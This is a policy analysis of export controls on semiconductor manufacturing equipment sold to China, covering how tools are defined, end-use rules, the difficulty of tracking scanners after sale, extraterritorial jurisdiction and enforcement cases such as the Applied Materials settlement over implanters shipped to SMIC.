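The H20 had much less computing power than the H100 but high memory bandwidth, which is very important for running a trained AI model. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well, this time because of its memory and link bandwidth. Each rule had defined chips precisely, but each time Nvidia had found a property that its customers valued and the rule didn't cover.

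Toolmakers could try the same thing. A firm could fit an etcher with 19 temperature elements instead of 20 to take it out of 3B001. The etcher would still fall under 3B993, which starts at ten elements, so the firm would avoid the nationwide licence requirement but not the rules for advanced fabs. A version with nine elements would fall outside both entries, though it might not etch as well. There is no well-documented case of a toolmaker designing a machine to fall just below an American threshold.

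Redesigning a product to escape the controls should be harder for scanners than for chips. Nvidia could cut the A800's link speed without reducing its calculating speed, but the scanner rule limits overlay, the alignment accuracy that a fab needs for multi-patterning. A less precise ASML scanner would suit a 28-nanometre fab but be a poor choice for a 7-nanometre one, which is roughly the rule's aim.

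Quantity also makes up for quality more easily with chips than with chipmaking tools. A Chinese company can link several H20s to do the work of one H100, though this takes more money and electricity. Adding more scanners with poor overlay lets a fab process more wafers, but the layers on each wafer are still poorly aligned, so the fab also discards more chips.

Officials also have a better chance of noticing changes in scanners than in chips, because new scanners arrive less often and have few buyers. Chip designers bring out new products every year or two and can sometimes make a less capable version by disabling part of an existing chip. Matheny and Flynn were right that tools are easier to define than chips, provided that the rule is based on what the machine does for the fab. Rules based on the number of valves and heating elements are easier to design around.

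### A scanner that makes both 28 and 7 nanometre chips

A harder problem is that one machine, such as the NXT:1980i, can be used for both permitted and forbidden production. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described this problem to a House subcommittee in November 2025. In *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball (2025) says the Dutch government let certain Chinese firms buy such scanners for older chips, and the firms then stockpiled them or diverted them to advanced lines.

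That description is too sweeping, since China has many fabs that do make 28-nanometre chips and need scanners for them. But the tool clearly has a dual use. The 2015 trade notice says ASML made the NXT:1980Di to support multi-patterning and work alongside EUV scanners. It was a tool for advanced fabs that later became suitable for older ones.

Better drafting cannot solve this, because a scanner shipped from the Netherlands to a 28-nanometre fab is identical to one that would go to a 7-nanometre fab. Any definition based on the machine has to include both or neither. Restricting the scanner for everyone would take away a tool that Chinese firms use to make car and appliance chips, but leaving it unrestricted would let China keep buying one of the main machines used to make its AI chips. Ball told the committee that every chip made by companies like Huawei depended on ASML's immersion scanners.

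Ball also questioned whether the United States should want to protect the 28-nanometre trade, because a country that dominated the supply of older chips could use that position as leverage. If one accepts that argument, the problem of defining which tools are controlled is mostly removed, because there is no longer a permitted use to protect. But American officials have defended the policy to allies and industry as a narrow control on advanced computing, and it would no longer be one.

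### Components

Matheny and Flynn wrote about complete machines, but China can also get a restricted tool by buying the parts and building it.

The control list covers a component of a listed tool if it is "specially designed" for that tool. Broadly, a part that is also used in uncontrolled equipment is not covered. A mirror for an EUV scanner is easy to classify because it has no other use. Vacuum pumps, valves and power supplies are much harder to classify because factories use similar ones to make solar cells, batteries and display screens.

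Ball told the subcommittee that American and allied firms could still sell China even some subcomponents of EUV scanners. He did not name them in his testimony, so it is hard to judge how much they matter. A general-purpose pump, for example, would do little for a Chinese EUV project that lacks good mirrors. His broader argument that uncontrolled parts help Chinese firms build their own advanced tools is more persuasive for etching and deposition, because Chinese companies already know how to assemble those machines.

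The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to deal with this by regulating parts according to their intended use. Its October 2022 rule required a licence for any item under American jurisdiction that the seller knew would be used to make chipmaking tools in China. This included ordinary goods that are not on the control list, such as basic raw materials. Suppliers objected, and in 2023 BIS agreed that the provision was too broad and narrowed it to items on the list.

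The narrower rule produces some odd results. Suppose an American firm sells a valve that is on the list. The firm needs a licence to sell it to a Chinese toolmaker for a new etcher. If a Chinese fab wants the valve to repair an etcher it already runs, this provision does not apply, and whether the firm needs a licence depends on which chips the fab makes. If the valve were too ordinary to be on the list, the firm could sell it to the toolmaker without a licence unless some other rule applied, for instance because the toolmaker was on the Entity List.

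Officials therefore risk controlling either too much or too little. A rule that covers every part would also restrict the trade in pumps and chemicals, but if it covers only specialised parts, a Chinese toolmaker can buy everything else and concentrate on making the few items it lacks.

### Upgrades after the sale

Engineers can improve a scanner's overlay after delivery by replacing parts, recalibrating the machine or installing new software. A fab could therefore buy a scanner just outside a control threshold and later upgrade it to a controlled level of performance.

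Several entries on the current list cover scanner upgrades. In the eCFR text, 3B001 covers kits that bring an immersion scanner's overlay to 1.5 nanometres or less, and 3B993 covers those that bring it to between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres. Another entry in 3B993 covers anything that raises a listed scanner's output by more than 1 per cent. The NXT:1980Di could process 275 wafers an hour when it went on sale, so a kit that raised this to 278 would have to be classified as a controlled item.

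The entries on overlay appear to have a gap. They cover a kit only if it both improves overlay and reduces the minimum feature size. The law calculates feature size from the wavelength and the aperture, and a kit that only improves alignment changes neither. Read literally, the entries would miss the most obvious kind of upgrade. BIS may read them differently, and other provisions may cover such a kit, including those on specially designed accessories and on software for using listed tools.

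Some improvements come from equipment other than the scanner. A separate machine can measure the shape of each wafer before exposure so that the scanner can compensate for it. BIS sensibly put such machines in 3B993 when they serve immersion or EUV scanners. But the overlay a fab gets on its chips still depends partly on what other equipment it owns, while the number that decides a scanner's classification describes only the scanner itself on the day of sale.

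### Rules based on use

If a tool's technical description cannot show whether it is for 28-nanometre or 7-nanometre production, a government can base the control on what the fab makes instead. In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence for any item under American jurisdiction, listed or not, that the seller knows will help make chips at a Chinese fab that produces "advanced-node" chips. It defined these as logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with the newer transistor designs, and memory chips beyond certain limits.

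The need for a licence depends on the fab rather than the machine, so lawyers no longer have to describe the tool. This solves the problem of the identical scanners, at least on paper. A later upgrade to a machine in an advanced fab also needs a licence, whatever the upgrade kit does.

The difficulty then lies in deciding what a seller "knows". Sellers rarely have a full view of a customer's production lines, and a parts supplier may sell through several distributors and never learn which fab is the final buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* deals with this by requiring a licence when a seller knows that a tool is going to a Chinese chip fab but does not know whether the fab makes advanced chips. The requirement covers anything in the list's sections on chipmaking tools,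 materials, software and technology.

BIS closed some other loopholes in its 2023 answers to companies. It said that a signed statement from the buyer is good practice but not conclusive, and that a seller who deliberately avoids finding out how the goods will be used is breaking the rules. One distributor sold to many customers and could not trace all its goods. BIS replied that the distributor would need a licence for all the goods except those it could show were not going into chipmaking in China.

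Companies asked BIS to publish a list of the fabs that make advanced chips, pointing out that two sellers could investigate the same buyer and reach opposite conclusions, and the more careful seller would lose the order. BIS agreed that naming companies was preferable where possible, and it has since added many to the Entity List. But it would not promise a complete list, so sellers still have to do their own research.

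The rule is therefore weakest in the case that matters most, when a fab makes 28-nanometre chips at the time of the seller's visit and changes its plans afterwards, because the test is what the seller knew at the time of export. It works well against a fab that is open about making 7-nanometre chips or one that refuses to answer. The law defines the forbidden use clearly enough, but it cannot supply the information needed to apply that definition, which depends on whether anyone can track a tool after its sale.

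### A definition based on what China cannot make

The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), in the text dated 27 March, would cover a tool or component if American officials determine that no "country of concern" makes it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's product. Countries of concern include China and Russia. The controls would apply throughout China, except at existing fabs that foreign companies own and run.

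This definition is functional, so officials would no longer need to guess which technical property makes a tool suitable for advanced chips, and a toolmaker could not avoid the control by removing a temperature element. It also fits the logic of a chokepoint better than a list of thresholds does, because it depends on whether the buyer could get a substitute at home. If Chinese firms already make a good equivalent, a ban mostly costs American and allied firms sales.

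But "high volume" and "comparable" are vague, and the bill does not define either. A Chinese scanner might match ASML's in resolution but break down twice as often. A Chinese etcher might be as good as Lam's for some steps and useless for others. Officials would have to decide whether such tools are comparable, using information from Chinese companies that have little reason to provide it. When BIS studied a single class of Chinese etchers in 2014 and 2015, officials travelled to China to see them. The MATCH Act would give the agencies 60 days to review every kind of tool, and then require a new review each year.

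Companies would also have an interest in the answer. A foreign toolmaker that wanted to keep selling would argue that its Chinese rivals had caught up, as SEMI's members did about etchers. A Chinese toolmaker might keep its progress quiet if it still needed foreign parts, or exaggerate it to make the controls look pointless.

The drafters added a list, apparently because they doubted that the functional test was enough on its own. The bill names all immersion DUV scanners, certain tools for making the vertical connections in stacked chips, cryogenic etchers and cobalt deposition tools, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Nobody would therefore have to decide whether China's first domestic immersion scanners were comparable to ASML's. The bill would also cover everything in 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 unless officials decided otherwise.

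Naming the whole class of immersion scanners would make the definition easier to apply, because regulators would no longer have to separate tools for advanced chips from tools for older ones. It would end the arguments about the K factor, the overlay of the NXT:1980i and most upgrade kits. It would also end the attempt to spare Chinese-owned fabs that make older chips. A Chinese company can buy some immersion scanners for a 28-nanometre line under the current American rules, but its application would face a policy of denial under the bill's countrywide controls.

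The functional test may also go out of date, because it refers to what countries of concern produce on the day the bill becomes law, even though the agencies must repeat their review annually. On a literal reading, a tool that Chinese firms learned to mass-produce in the second year would stay under control until the Act expired in the fifth. By then, the control would be costing foreign toolmakers sales without depriving Chinese fabs of much.

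## Whether tools can be tracked after they are sold

A rule about how a buyer uses a tool works only if someone can find out what happens to the tool after delivery. That can mean finding out whether it crossed a border, where it is now, or what it is making. Matheny and Flynn expected monitoring to be easy because toolmakers sell few machines and each one is large and expensive. A scanner's size makes it hard to smuggle and awkward to move, but doesn't help anyone find out which chips it prints.

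### Scanners and AI chips as cargo

An EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes, while an AI chip on its circuit board weighs a kilogram or two. The scanner travels to customers in huge cargo planes and then needs extensive installation and calibration (Liu, 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*).

AI chips are also worth far more by weight than chipmaking tools. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counts at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. A previous-generation EUV scanner costs $183 million, or about $1,000 a kilogram, so AI chips are worth at least 15 times as much by weight.

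ASML's *Financial performance* records sales of 48 EUV scanners in 2025 and 44 in 2024, a little under one a week. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, one family of AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026, or about six a minute.

| | EUV scanner | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 180 tonnes | 1–2 kilograms with its board |
| Price | $183–380 million | About $30,000 |
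| Recent output | 48 in 2025 | About 800,000 of one family in three months |
| World total | 314 running, 26 retired | Equal to roughly 22 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025 |
| Smuggled into China | None publicly known | Equal to 290,000–1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025 |

Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s have been smuggled into China, about a third of the country's total and 3 per cent of the world's. If the same share of the world's EUV scanners had been smuggled into China, it would have about ten of them.

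The range is wide because most of the evidence is indirect. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the bottom of the range assumes that almost no smuggling went unnoticed. An earlier study, announced in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. The study found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS 2025). The sellers' stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s, but the study treated this data as probably unreliable.

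Small purchases are even harder to find. C4ADS reports that restricted chips often appear inside large orders for many products from many suppliers, but a lithography scanner could not be hidden in an order for office computers.

### Immersion scanners in China

Tools compare so well with chips partly because the comparison uses EUV machines, which no Chinese company has ever been allowed to buy. Immersion scanners have gone to China lawfully for years, and SMIC uses them to make its 7-nanometre chips.

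ASML's annual reports put its worldwide sales of immersion scanners at about 80 in 2022, 125 in 2023 and 130 in 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained China's share of those sales from the company, which allows a rough estimate of how many went there:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML immersion scanners sold worldwide | About 80 | 125 | About 130 |
| China's share | 26% | 45% | 70% |
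| Implied sales to China | 21 | 56 | 91 |

China therefore bought about 170 in three years, on top of those it already had. ASML's China manager said in 2023 that the country had about 1,400 of the company's DUV lithography and measuring machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*. The figure of 600 in that headline was a mistranslation. ASML did not say how many of the 1,400 were immersion scanners.

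Few of these machines will wear out soon. ASML (2025) says that about 95 per cent of the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use. Based on recent rates of production, the world probably has well over a thousand immersion scanners, several times the number of EUV machines.

Chinese companies appear to have stockpiled some of the machines they bought, ordering them before they were needed in case a later rule stopped the sale. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 24 per cent in the second quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, just as the Dutch licence requirement took effect. In 2024, Chinese orders for the newly restricted NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero, and orders for the less precise NXT:1980i nearly tripled.

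But officials cannot tell stockpiling from ordinary growth by sales figures alone. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog Fueled Surge* (2026) attributes the surge to a backlog of orders. China also has many new fabs for older chips, and weak demand elsewhere raised its share of ASML's sales. In July 2025 ASML expected China to provide about 25 per cent of that year's revenue, but the final figure was 33 per cent. ASML takes the orders and still underestimated China's share by that much, so a foreign official has little chance of working out how many scanners China's fabs need.

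A machine in storage is also hard to find because it needs no repairs and sends no data to its maker. The best chance to notice it is when someone installs it, which has to happen before it can make chips.

### Kinds of evidence

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that American export controls assume someone can verify how a buyer uses a product and detect its diversion, but provide no means of doing either. Officials have to rely on other evidence:

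| Evidence | Did the tool cross a border? | Where is it now? | What is it making? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and licence records | Yes, if the seller declared it | Only the stated destination | Only the stated use |
| Toolmakers' service records and remote diagnostics | Sometimes | Yes, while contact lasts | Perhaps |
| Inspections | Sometimes | Yes, on the day of the visit | Partly |
| Satellite images of fabs | No | No | No, though they show a fab growing |
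| Teardowns of finished chips | No | No | Yes, but not on which machine |

Customs records can point to large-scale smuggling, but they don't help anyone find a particular chip. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of it may have an innocent explanation, since two countries can record the same goods differently if they travel through a third.

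### The suspected EUV scanner

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders that Washington believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that unnamed officials accused the company of exporting EUV-related equipment but declined to show evidence, citing its sensitivity. ASML denied ever shipping China an EUV machine or any component "specially designed" for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

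At the end of July, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) noted in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that no supporting evidence had yet become public. There is therefore no public evidence that an EUV machine has reached a Chinese fab.

Gerstl's *ASML Reportedly Delivers Chip Machinery to China* describes documents circulating in Washington that contain ASML's count of running and retired EUV scanners, none of them in China. ASML says it can automatically detect when a scanner stops, behaves unusually or loses its connection. It also says customers cannot take a scanner apart, move it and restart it without the company's help.

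The company has an obvious interest in this account, but officials could check it by visiting and counting the 314 running scanners. These belong to a small number of chipmakers and research centres, mostly in countries friendly to the United States. Officials could not feasibly count the world's AI chips in the same way.

Retired machines and spare parts are harder to track. A scanner that is switched off sends no alert when someone dismantles it, and its modules are much easier to ship than the whole machine. The Shenzhen prototype that Reuters described contained parts from older ASML machines. ASML's denial covers only what ASML shipped, so it could be true even if another owner had sold parts to China. The company reports reusing 90 per cent of the parts returned by customers and its own factories, but that figure excludes parts that are never returned.

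A stolen scanner would also be less useful than a smuggled AI chip, which works fully once it is installed in a suitable server. Gilli and colleagues think that a stolen scanner could speed up Chinese work on components and reveal some design choices, but would not replace ASML's experience and suppliers.

### Lawful machines and forbidden chips

A Chinese company can lawfully buy an immersion scanner to make older chips and then use it to make advanced ones. The House Select Committee on the CCP warns that a buyer could pass a tool on to another fab, or keep it and make more advanced chips than American officials had assessed. Tracking the tool's location would not detect the second case, because the tool never moves.

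The public evidence that tools have been diverted after sale is circumstantial. Khan knew of no case in 2021. Ball told Congress in 2025 that Chinese buyers stockpile or divert scanners such as the NXT:1980i, but did not name a fab. The House committee relied on sales figures and on ties between companies. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips, so it must have suitable scanners, but it could have bought them legally before the controls.

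Still, a small amount of diversion would matter a great deal. The NXT:1980Di can process 275 wafers an hour, and a 7-nanometre chip needs up to 34 immersion exposures. If a scanner averages 60 per cent of its top speed, an assumption made only for illustration, its output over the 730 hours in a month is:

wafers per month = 275 × 0.6 × 730 / 34 = about 3,500

An inspector could account for 94 per cent of the immersion scanners that China bought between 2022 and 2024 and still miss ten. Ten scanners could do the immersion lithography for a large advanced fab processing 35,000 wafers a month, as long as the fab had enough of every other tool.

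### Buyers with ties to Huawei

Sometimes a machine's location is known, but it is unclear who controls the fab. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that three Chinese chipmakers, SwaySure, PST and SiEn, were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five leading toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. The committee links all three to Huawei. An investment company of the Shenzhen city government owns both SwaySure and PST, as well as SiCarrier, a toolmaker that works with Huawei. The United States did not restrict the three chipmakers until December 2024, after they had bought large quantities of equipment.

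Lam Research's sales show a similar pattern. From 2023 to 2024, its sales to Chinese companies already under American restrictions fell by about $900 million. Its sales to all the companies that were under restriction by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion, so most of those 2024 sales went to companies Washington had not yet restricted. The committee suspects these companies had taken over the work of the restricted ones. It does not accuse Lam of breaking the law, and part of the increase may have come from new fabs buying their first machines.

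Common ownership causes the same problem among memory chipmakers. The committee classes the memory maker CXMT as restricted, but CXJD, which has the same ultimate owner, was not restricted and bought from all five toolmakers. IAPS also says Huawei uses a sprawling network of affiliates to obtain immersion scanners.

A tracking device would not have helped in any of these cases, because it would have shown each machine where the seller delivered it. Officials needed to know who owned the buyer and who it made chips for. They could look for that in company registers and contracts, but Huawei can be a fab's main customer without owning it.

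### Inspections, satellites and teardowns

IAPS notes that American officials need permission from Chinese state authorities to inspect a Chinese fab, and Beijing has little reason to help enforce rules it rejects. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can add the buyer to a list of companies it has been unable to verify. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to the Entity List. Refusal can therefore hurt Chinese buyers, but BIS still doesn't learn what the fab was making.

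An inspector who is allowed into a fab can read a scanner's serial number and confirm that it is in the right building, but would need to see its logs, its masks or some half-finished wafers to learn what it is being used to make. The logs would be especially useful because they could reveal multi-patterning, which sends each wafer through the scanner many more times. But chipmakers guard this information closely, even from their own suppliers, and they have time to prepare if they expect a visit.

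Analysts can monitor a fab by satellite without needing permission. The images show new buildings, power connections and cooling equipment, so analysts can estimate how fast the site is growing. The images don't show the scanners, which are indoors, and a fab for 28-nanometre chips looks much like one for 7-nanometre chips from above.

A teardown gives firmer evidence of what a company can make. In its 2026 teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest process, SemiAnalysis could measure the features SMIC had printed, but it could not determine from the chip which scanner had printed them or whether the seller had delivered that scanner for another purpose. Teardowns also come late, because turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months, according to ASML (2025), and more time passes before the product reaches a shop.

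### What toolmakers know and must disclose

Toolmakers know more about machines in China than any foreign government does, because they install and repair many of them. ASML's engineers use machine diagnostics to plan maintenance, and the company has a repair centre in Beijing. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for American licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of the applications that the House committee reviewed. Those applications suggest that ASML knew in some detail what equipment the customers had.

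It is less clear how much toolmakers know about what a machine is making. ASML's description of automatic alerts covers EUV scanners, and a Chinese fab might not let a DUV scanner send data abroad. An engineer who repairs a scanner may see signs of multi-patterning or only the faulty part.

Toolmakers can also lose track of a machine when its owner sells it. ASML sold 38 used lithography systems in 2024 and 27 in 2025, according to ASML (2026), and its customers sell others themselves. ASML refurbishes and services older machines, which helps it keep in touch with the new owners, but a buyer who uses an independent repair firm might never contact ASML.

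The law requires toolmakers to disclose only part of what they know. A company that applies for a licence has to name the buyer and the intended use, and American exporters must keep records of their sales for five years. Individual licences can add reporting conditions, but toolmakers have no general duty to report where a machine is years later or what it makes. The House committee got its customer data by asking the five toolmakers, which all cooperated, but it published mostly totals, so outsiders cannot trace particular machines.

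The committee recommends that toolmakers sell only to final users, notify BIS of their exports and fit tools with location tracking. Tracking would suit scanners well, since there are few of them and a tracker would add almost nothing to their high price. It could reveal that a machine had moved between fabs. To detect that a fab had switched to advanced chips, toolmakers would have to report how its scanners were used, and Chinese customers would probably object to that much more strongly than to location tracking.

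Toolmakers also have commercial reasons not to look too closely at where their tools end up. China provided a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and a company that reports a customer may lose its business. American rules forbid sellers from deliberately staying ignorant, but sellers can comply with much less than a full investigation.

A ban on servicing, as the MATCH Act proposes, would probably slow Chinese fabs down, because their machines would break more often and take longer to repair. But it would also make tracking harder. Foreign engineers would no longer visit those fabs, so governments would lose their best source of information about the scanners already in China.

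## How the controls are enforced, and against whom

American officials enforce tool controls mainly against the sellers, because they cannot fine the managers of a Chinese fab or take back its machines. This is easier for tools than for AI chips. A few large firms with public accounts and much to lose sell most of the advanced tools, whereas a chip smuggler may be a small trading company that closes when investigators arrive. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes one such firm, Applied Materials, which had about 34,000 employees and earned roughly 90 per cent of its revenue outside the United States. A ban on exporting would therefore threaten most of its business.

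Buyers also depend on these firms for years. SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, and many of them still run. SMIC's leaders later pressed Applied to send ion implanters quickly because a shortage was delaying a Beijing fab's expansion. But a fab may be able to buy implanters from another supplier. In January 2021 one of Applied's managers warned that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door". If those competitors are free to sell, punishing Applied just shifts the order to them.

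### How far American jurisdiction extends

American products are the simplest case. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, American jurisdiction covers anything inside the United States, even goods passing through, and any American-made product wherever it is. If a fab in Malaysia resells an American etcher to China ten years after buying it, the sale still needs any licence the rules require at that time.

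Foreign machines with American parts come under the de minimis test, which depends on how much of the machine's value is American. BIS gives the formula:

American share = value of controlled American content / value of the machine × 100

A foreign-made machine comes under American jurisdiction if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* generally count a part as "controlled" if it would itself need a licence for the machine's destination. A machine full of ordinary American pumps and cables can therefore have a controlled share of zero.

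BIS has also set the threshold at zero for some machines. One rule covers scanners in the class of ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i when the buyer makes advanced logic chips, so a single controlled American part can bring a Dutch scanner under American law. The zero threshold does not apply if the exporting country controls the machine, as the Netherlands has done since September 2024.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule can apply to a product with no American parts. It covers foreign products made directly with certain American technology or software, or with essential factory equipment derived from them. In *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*, a guide for Japanese exporters, Hamamoto (2026) counts 11 versions of the rule, each limited to particular products, destinations or buyers. The version aimed at Huawei dates from May 2020 and covers products of any kind.

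American law also restricts people. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that "US persons" needed a licence for certain activities that support advanced chipmaking in China. The term includes citizens, permanent residents and companies formed under American law, but not subsidiaries incorporated abroad. A year later BIS exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries, so among individuals, the restriction now mainly affects Americans employed by Chinese firms.

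### The December 2024 extension to foreign-made tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that by 2024 Chinese fabs were still buying foreign tools that depended on American technology. That December it added two versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for chipmaking tools. One covers many of the most advanced tools bound for China. The other covers a much longer list, including ordinary tools, but only for buyers marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. Morgan Lewis counted 16 such entries, nine of them new to the list, in *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). By August 2026 the regulation also covered any Chinese fab making advanced logic or DRAM, the main type of working memory, whether or not BIS had listed it.

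Both versions apply to a tool that merely contains a chip made with equipment derived from American technology. BIS found American tools so common in chip factories that it told sellers to presume every chip was made with at least one. Modern chipmaking tools all contain chips, so the presumption brings nearly all the listed tools under American jurisdiction, unless the seller can show otherwise.

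BIS then exempted most of the main toolmaking countries. *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, whose exporters generally need no American licence for these tools. BIS reasoned that their governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and can control the tools themselves. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel host toolmakers' plants but are not on the list.

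### One Japanese etcher, test by test

Suppose a Japanese company assembles an advanced etcher in Japan and sells it for $10 million to a Chinese fab with a Footnote 5 mark. The etcher contains $3 million of American parts, of which $1.8 million would need a licence for export to China.

1. **American goods:** The company built the etcher in Japan with parts from several countries, so it is not an American product.
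2. **De minimis:** The controlled American share is 1.8 / 10 = 18 per cent, below the 25 per cent threshold. In December 2024 BIS set the threshold at zero for advanced tools that contain an American chip, but the exemption for Japan covers that rule too.
3. **Foreign Direct Product Rule:** The etcher contains chips, so BIS presumes that it falls under American jurisdiction. No American licence is necessary, however, because an exporter in Japan is shipping it and the company's headquarters are not in China.
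4. **US persons:** Japanese staff can install the etcher without an American licence, and so can an American engineer on the company's payroll. If the Chinese fab hired that engineer directly, the engineer would probably need one.

The United States therefore claims jurisdiction over the etcher but leaves the export decision to Japan, which added advanced chipmaking tools to its own control list in July 2023.

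The answer can change if the company ships from somewhere else. For a foreign-made tool that contains a chip and is going to a Footnote 5 fab, the December 2024 rules work out roughly as follows:

| Exporter | Advanced tool | Slightly less advanced tool (3B993) | Ordinary tool (3B991) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese firm, from Japan | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Japanese firm, from Malaysia | Licence, unless Malaysia has equivalent controls | Licence | No licence |
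| American firm, from Malaysia | Licence, unless Malaysia has equivalent controls | Licence | Licence |
| South Korean firm, from South Korea | Licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | Licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | No licence |

American firms face the strictest treatment, even when they manufacture abroad, so their plants in Malaysia and Singapore are no longer much use for supplying blacklisted Chinese chipmakers.

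Hamamoto notes that the Huawei version of the rule does not exempt Japan. But it also lacks the clause about chips inside a product, so its application to an etcher going to Huawei would depend on whether the Japanese factory's own essential equipment, including its testing equipment, derived from listed American technology.

### Applied Materials and SMIC

According to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*, Applied Materials paid the second-highest penalty in BIS's history because it was wrong about what counts as an American product.

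Applied Materials built ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts. In spring 2020 it expected new restrictions on SMIC and began planning to move the last stages of production to South Korea. On 25 September BIS told the company that many shipments to SMIC now needed a licence. The next day a manager told staff they needed to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December.

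Applied then started building the machines in Massachusetts, sent the half-finished modules and remaining parts to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and testing, and shipped the finished machines to SMIC. It made 54 such shipments between March 2021 and June 2022. The equipment in these and two attempted shipments was worth $126.25 million in total. Applied's shipping system automatically blocked orders for SMIC, but staff overrode the block when a machine passed their checklist.

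The checklist included a test of whether the Korean work had "substantially transformed" the machine, which Applied's trade staff thought would make it a foreign product. That test comes from customs law, not the export regulations. BIS concluded that the implanters were still American because Applied had started building them in the United States for a SMIC order and had sent almost all the parts from there. The de minimis test did not apply because it covers only foreign-made goods.

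These were ordinary tools, classified under 3B991, and Applied had previously sold most such machines to SMIC without a licence. They now needed a licence only because SMIC was the buyer. Applied knew this and applied for more than 100 licences for SMIC between 2020 and 2022, but it did not wait for the answers. Applied's plan was profitable, but BIS accepted that it rested on a misunderstanding.

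Applied settled in February 2026, admitting the conduct and agreeing to pay $252.5 million. BIS said this was twice the value of the shipments, the most the law allows, and that the staff and executives responsible no longer worked for the company. Applied must also complete two audits. BIS imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it, and can activate it if Applied fails to pay or complete the audits.

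The fine was about 1 per cent of Applied's revenue in 2022. It still made the shipments a bad bargain in hindsight, because no profit margin covers a fine of twice the sale price. Before the fact, a company would also consider its chance of avoiding punishment. If a seller makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, a figure chosen only for illustration, the maximum fine outweighs the profit when the chance of paying it is above one in five:

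break-even chance = 0.40 / 2 = 20 per cent

Applied had more at stake than the profit on its implanters. It estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost more than $1 billion a year, which makes the fine look smaller. The suspended export ban is a much greater threat, but Washington would hesitate to put it into effect because fabs in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea also need Applied's machines.

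Enforcement was also slow, with more than five years between the first violation and the settlement. The order does not require SMIC to return the implanters. Penalties may deter future sellers, but they come too late to affect equipment a fab has already installed.

The decision leaves companies a reason to move more production abroad, because BIS relied on the Korean plant having added few or no parts from outside the United States. An implanter actually made in South Korea would have been a harder case in 2021, and even under the December 2024 rules, an ordinary Korean-made one appears to need no American licence.

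### Other cases and BIS's resources

Hamamoto describes a larger settlement, of $300 million, which the manufacturer Seagate reached in 2023 over sales of hard disk drives to Huawei that violated the Foreign Direct Product Rule. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a front for the National University of Defense Technology. The university was one of the four Chinese organisations that lost access to Intel's supercomputer chips in 2015.

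Companies that report their own mistakes can receive much smaller fines. In November 2024 the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 for sending $17.1 million of wafers to a listed affiliate of SMIC without a licence. The fine was about 3 per cent of the goods' value, compared with 200 per cent for Applied.

BIS is small for the work it does. Its 2024 budget was $191 million, less than Applied's penalty, and it employs between 500 and 600 people. They handle exports of all dual-use products to every country, and Applied alone has sent them more than 1,100 licence applications. The bureau therefore depends on companies to check their own customers.

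One part of the December 2024 rules lets a particular listed Chinese chipmaker keep buying older tools without individual licences, provided that the seller monitors how they are used. The seller must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) 45 days before each shipment, report the installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the machine is not making advanced chips. If the seller learns otherwise, it has one business day to tell BIS. BIS expected 306 shipments a year under this arrangement. These tools are supervised more closely than most in China, but the reports come from a company that wants to keep its customer.

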